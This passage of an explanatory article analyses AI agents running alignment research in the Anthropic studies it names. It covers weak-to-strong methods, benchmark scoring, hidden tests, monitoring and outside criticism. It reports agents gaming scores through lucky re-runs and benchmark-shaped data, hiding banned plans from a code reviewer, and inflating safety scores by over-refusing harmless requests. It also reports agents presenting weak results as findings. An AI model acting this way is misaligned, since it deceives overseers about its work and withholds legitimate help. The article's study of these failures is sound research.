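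The hints made a large difference too. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having a model train on its own labels. According to Anthropic's April summary, these agents reached almost three times the human score, which would be a little under 0.69. The researchers had also used many development runs, not counted in the 800 hours, to find out how the agents worked best. For example, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

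The agents and the human researchers probably differed most in their access to test scores. The agents could make unlimited submissions, so their PGR of 0.97 is the best of many attempts. The humans' 0.23 is also a best result, but probably from far fewer attempts. Wen and colleagues report no score for the winning method on chat questions that the agents had never queried. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and a 10-point gap, picking the best of 100 equally good models added 0.36 to the PGR by luck alone. The agents lead by 0.74, so such luck is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

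The disqualified entries are of little help in interpreting the chat result. Anthropic mentions two kinds, which relied on counting answers and running programs, and these methods work only on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues don't report whether the agents picked lucky seeds or extracted labels on the chat task, or what happened to any such entries.

A fairer experiment would give several teams of people the same code, hints, hours and scoring server as the agents, and the same freedom to invent methods. The experimenters would then score each side's final method once, on new questions.

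### One of the winning methods

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It starts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the unsupervised method that looks for answers that fit together inside a model. It works as follows:

1. Train a CCS probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one that fits best. The probe sorts replies into two groups without showing which group is better, so use the reading that agrees with most of the weak teacher's labels.
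2. Compare the probe's verdict on each training pair with the teacher's. Where they agree, give the pair a high weight if either is confident. Where they disagree, give it a very low weight.
3. Briefly fine-tune the student on pairs sampled according to these weights, showing each pair in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the student's parameters, and move in the direction of changes that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
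5. Repeat everything with 16 random seeds, drop the most extreme predictions and average the rest.

Step 4 uses no labels. Suppose the student gives the first reply a probability *p* of being better, and after the swap gives the new first reply a probability *p*′. The score for the pair is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*′)|) × |2*p* − 1|,

where the first factor measures consistency and the second confidence. A student that answers 0.9 and then 0.1 has picked the same reply both times, and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that answers 0.9 both times has picked whichever reply came first, and scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

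People could follow this recipe without knowing any correct answers, although the agents had test scores to guide them while developing it. The weak teacher has a fairly small role. The method uses it to determine how to read the probe and to provide labels for a short round of training, then uses the student's own judgments.

Wen and colleagues had worried that agents would raise the score by adding more and more tricks. The methods did become more complicated early on, but their complexity then stayed about level while the PGR kept rising. Some good methods were also simple. One reached a PGR of 0.68 by training the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then continuing on all of them with smaller steps. The researchers' own baselines included training only on confident labels, and none exceeded 0.23 on this task. It seems human researchers could easily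 have found such a small change, so the 0.23 probably understates what they could have done with more attempts.

### Mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues next applied two of the agents' chat methods to the mathematics and code tasks. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to add or remove parts of a method. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the best human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on judgments the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for programs than for mathematical solutions.

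These results make it less likely that the best method relied on a quirk of chat data. But the teacher and student were the same two models throughout, and in all three tasks each question has two possible answers, which are correct about equally often. Retuning also requires a score, and if the researchers used test scores, the results on mathematics and code are somewhat too high as well.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

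The team also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which chat replies are more helpful. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but in the technical post Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best score.

This method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, and combines the two sources using Bayes' rule. If the teacher has picked reply A, the new label for A is

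π*t* / [π*t* + (1 − π)*f*],

where π is the strong model's initial probability that A is better, *t* is the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and *f* is the chance that it picks A when B is better. The student trains on the new labels, its predictions help to improve the labels again, and the cycle runs twice.

The following example uses *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.4.

| Strong model's initial probability for A | New label for A after the teacher picks A |
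|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |

In the first two rows, the strong model's preference against the teacher's choice is large enough to reverse the label. In the last row it has no preference, so the label still favours the teacher's choice. Wen and colleagues had this problem with Sonnet 4, whose initial preferences on the company's data were too weak to correct many labels. The best version of the method improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

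Wen and colleagues suspect that they questioned the model badly, because they asked for a bare "A" or "B" and it might have given clearer preferences if it could reason first. According to the full headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production". This is too strong a claim to base on a trial of a single method that was not the agents' best. The trial also changed the models, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which change was responsible. Still, the study offers no evidence that any of the agents' methods works at production scale. Wen and colleagues expect that some won't, since agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

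### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts

The agents' shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the out-of-distribution questions, so testing on those questions could not expose them. The problems in these two tasks changed, but the method for turning them into labelled examples seems to have stayed the same.

| Shortcut | What changed in the out-of-distribution test | What probably stayed the same |
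|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most common answer | The source of the problems | Several solutions per problem, with labels based on the final answer |
| Grouping programs by author | The difficulty of the problems | The models that wrote the programs |
| Running the programs | The difficulty of the problems | Labels based on running the programs |

The shortcut can even score higher on a test like this. Suppose one judge reads each solution and another only counts how many solutions reach each answer, and both score 85% in-distribution. On harder problems, the first might drop to 75% because the reasoning is harder to follow, while the second might drop only to 83% because most solvers still agree on the right answer. A researcher would conclude that counting answers generalises better.

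Wen and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents several domains and datasets, then testing their methods on entirely new datasets. A new dataset needs a new way of producing labels as well as new questions. A method that counts answers could still score well on another collection of mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each, but it would fail on expert-marked proofs or chat replies. Even testing on chat, mathematics and code together would not reveal that a method depends on evenly balanced labels.

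### Ten alignment failures with several benchmarks each

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a design that fixed several of these problems. Their agents, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to stop one of ten kinds of misbehavior, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). The study had no weak teacher. Public benchmarks already measured each kind of failure, and Chen and colleagues contrast this with scalable oversight, where success is harder to measure. So the study concerns how to test agents' methods, and its results don't show that any oversight method works.

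For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed between 44 and 221 methods per failure and 1,601 in all, each with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents raised a combined score from three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the study measures how much of the gap to a perfect score the training closed:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

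A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. Unlike PGR, this measure doesn't require training a second model to set the ceiling.

The combined score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions, found by multiplying the *n* fractions together and taking the *n*th root. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. The three methods in this example have the same ordinary average.

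| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Method Y | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Method Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Because the score is a geometric mean, an agent can't do well by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the others. But the weakest benchmark has a very large effect on the score. With closed fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20, and if the last fraction rises to 0.05, the mean rises to 0.34. The benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average, so for a model that started at 50%, this increase could come from four more correct answers.

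### The hidden benchmark and the audit

The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples. The hidden benchmark's data was stored under a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. Before each method ran, another copy of Claude checked its code for banned data and for help from larger models. The agent also had to write a short description of the method before it knew the result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

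For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the hidden benchmark differed from the tasks the agents worked with. For prompt injection, the agents worked with text tasks, while the hidden benchmark tested a model that used tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of other games from a collection the agents were already being scored on, so a quirk of the whole collection could have affected both sets of results.

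The team also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, which made it a validation set. They therefore ran a separate test, Petri, that they didn't use to select methods. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, and another rates the result from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every type of failure and conversation length. The methods also remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger.

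For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, which also gives some idea of how much the later stages of the search achieved. Lower ratings are better.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

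Nearly all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner had a higher benchmark score than a method from the middle of the leaderboard but did no better in the audit. The top methods may have fitted the benchmarks more closely without improving the model's behaviour, or further improvements may have been too small to detect. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods per failure.

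Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented Petri's scenarios and rated the replies, so the two roles may share blind spots. Petri was also not a separate test in the study's most ambitious experiment, because Claude Sonnet 5 was directly trying to raise the Petri score of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% could be inflated, like any score an agent can query repeatedly.

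### What happened with only one benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt injection experiment but gave the agents a single benchmark to improve on. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse than before training on the other (−11.9%).

They then ran a larger version on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and all three improved their scores. But when the researchers tested each team's best method on the other measures in the set, the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

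Models could also score well on single benchmarks by refusing too much. On one benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusals had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In an extreme case, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this problem and added a check, without which the search would have selected models that were safe mainly because they refused too many requests to be useful.

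In the April study, the agents also searched on a single task, yet their best method worked well on mathematics. Searching on one task therefore doesn't always produce a narrow method. Chen and colleagues found that the amount of transfer depends on the benchmark and is hard to predict, so they advise using as many benchmarks as possible.

### Cheating and hidden costs

After the search, a monitoring system checked the agents' records, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Some were flagged for more than one kind of cheating.

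| Type of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Running the same model again in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Creating training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a banned plan from the reviewer | 8 |

One agent justified repeated runs by calling them "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. The study reports none of the flagged methods as its result.

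The true number may be higher, because the monitor relies partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. The April and August rates of cheating can't be compared, because Wen and colleagues don't report how many of their agents' methods broke the rules.

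Some methods also made the models worse at other things. In the appendix to the full study, Chen and colleagues report that the score for following precise instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working without degrading capabilities. These methods passed the capability check because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The check could rule out a collapse, as the researchers acknowledge, but it couldn't show that the models were as capable as before.

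### The second comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also compared their agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to write each proposal and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then trained a model using each proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures. The teams of agents took between 0 and 14.5 hours to overtake the best human proposal, and 6.4 hours on average.

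This human baseline is broader than April's, and the participants were free to propose new methods. But they never saw a score and couldn't revise anything, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards, and they don't treat the comparison as direct.

The lack of revision may matter more than the bias. In three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A method must improve every benchmark to score above zero, and a single trial run would have shown whether it did. An experienced researcher could then have adjusted the method, as the agents did.

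The choice of averages can also make the difference look larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people 20%. The first figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the second averages all six human proposals. The agents' best method scored 20% higher than the best human proposal, which is a much smaller difference.

The agents cost about $4 an hour for use of the model, compared with $150 for a researcher. They did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

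### Criticism from outside Anthropic

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worry about how the benchmarks are chosen. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use Wen and colleagues' study as an example of agents optimising a measure that people designed. Someone still has to judge whether a higher PGR reflects better supervision or only a better score. They argue that people often make such judgments badly, and that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The problem could get worse if agents later design the measures too, because a hidden flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

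Chen and colleagues respond that their setting is comparatively safe because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, decides whether a method works. That is true of each score, but people still had to decide what the benchmarks should cover and which side effects to check. For example, in a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers rejected the submission with the highest combined safety score, 48, because a check that someone had chosen to include showed that it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6.

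Another criticism is that this kind of success shows little about research in general. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) classify the April study as a narrow task with an automatic score, and describe its human baseline as "a bounded human comparison". They argue that raising a score doesn't test whether an agent can choose good hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed.

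To test this, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had outscored the 28 researchers in the August study, and had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and then presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

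Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The comparison is also unequal, because the human researchers had spent months on their research and the agents had six days. But more time might not have helped the agents much, because they stopped hours early with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.
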